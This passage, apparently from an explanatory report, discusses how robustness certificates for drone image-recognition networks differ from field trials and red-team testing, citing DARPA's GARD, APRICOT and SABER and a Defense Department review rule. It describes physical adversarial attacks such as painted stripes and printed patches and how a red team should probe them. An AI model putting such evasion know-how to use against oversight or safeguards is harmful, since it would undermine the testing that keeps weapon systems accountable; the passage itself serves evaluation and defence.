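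A salesman might summarize the same results as "certified robust to camouflage". This summary omits that 41% of the photographs have no proof and that the share with a proof is much lower for ambulances. Readers may also take "robust" to mean that the network will recognize new vehicles, which the proof doesn't address. "Camouflage" is the most misleading word, because soldiers use it for nets, branches and paint over a whole vehicle, all of which the full statement excludes. A commander who relied on the summary might send the drone against trucks with striped paint, which the certificate doesn't cover.

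### What field trials and red teams add

Field trials test the whole system, including the detector that makes the crops, the camera's exposure, image compression and the operator, so they can supply evidence for the third and fourth premises. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls for repeated evaluation as autonomous systems gain capabilities.

Trials need many independent encounters to support a strong claim. If a drone passes 300 different ambulances and never labels one a target, testers can be 95% confident that the error rate under those conditions is below about 1%. Flying over one ambulance 300 times would show much less. A certificate for photographs of the ambulances can show that the successes did not depend on fine pixel noise, but it can't replace these flights.

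In adversarial testing, a red team plays the enemy. It should receive the weights and the full certificate statement, then try what a crew could do with paint, nets, panels and smoke. It should begin with changes the certificate doesn't cover, since searching inside the certified set for a change that defeats a certified image would waste time. It is still worth running one test inside the set, in which the team pastes pictures of panels into certified photographs and runs them on the drone's own processor. Any wrong label would reveal an error in the proof, the software or the hardware.

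Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), one of two programs DARPA has run in this area, produced public tools for attacking and defending networks, a testbed called Armory, and APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in public places. A developer could use these to see how a patch defense handles real prints and cameras. The photographs show everyday scenes, so they provide little evidence about military vehicles seen from the air.

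The newer program, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is meant to build a red team that can attack AI-enabled battlefield systems under realistic conditions. Such testing is much closer to what the directive requires. DARPA appears to have published no failure rates from SABER, so the program's public record can't yet show whether networks with certificates withstand physical attacks better than networks without them.

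An enemy may later use a countermeasure that the red team did not try. The Department of Defense directive requires another senior review of an autonomous weapon if expected countermeasures differ substantially from those officials considered when they approved it. Whole-vehicle stripes could trigger such a review for a weapon approved before May 2026. Reviewers would see from the certificate's exclusions that no proof had covered such paint, and from the trial records whether anyone had flown the weapon against it.
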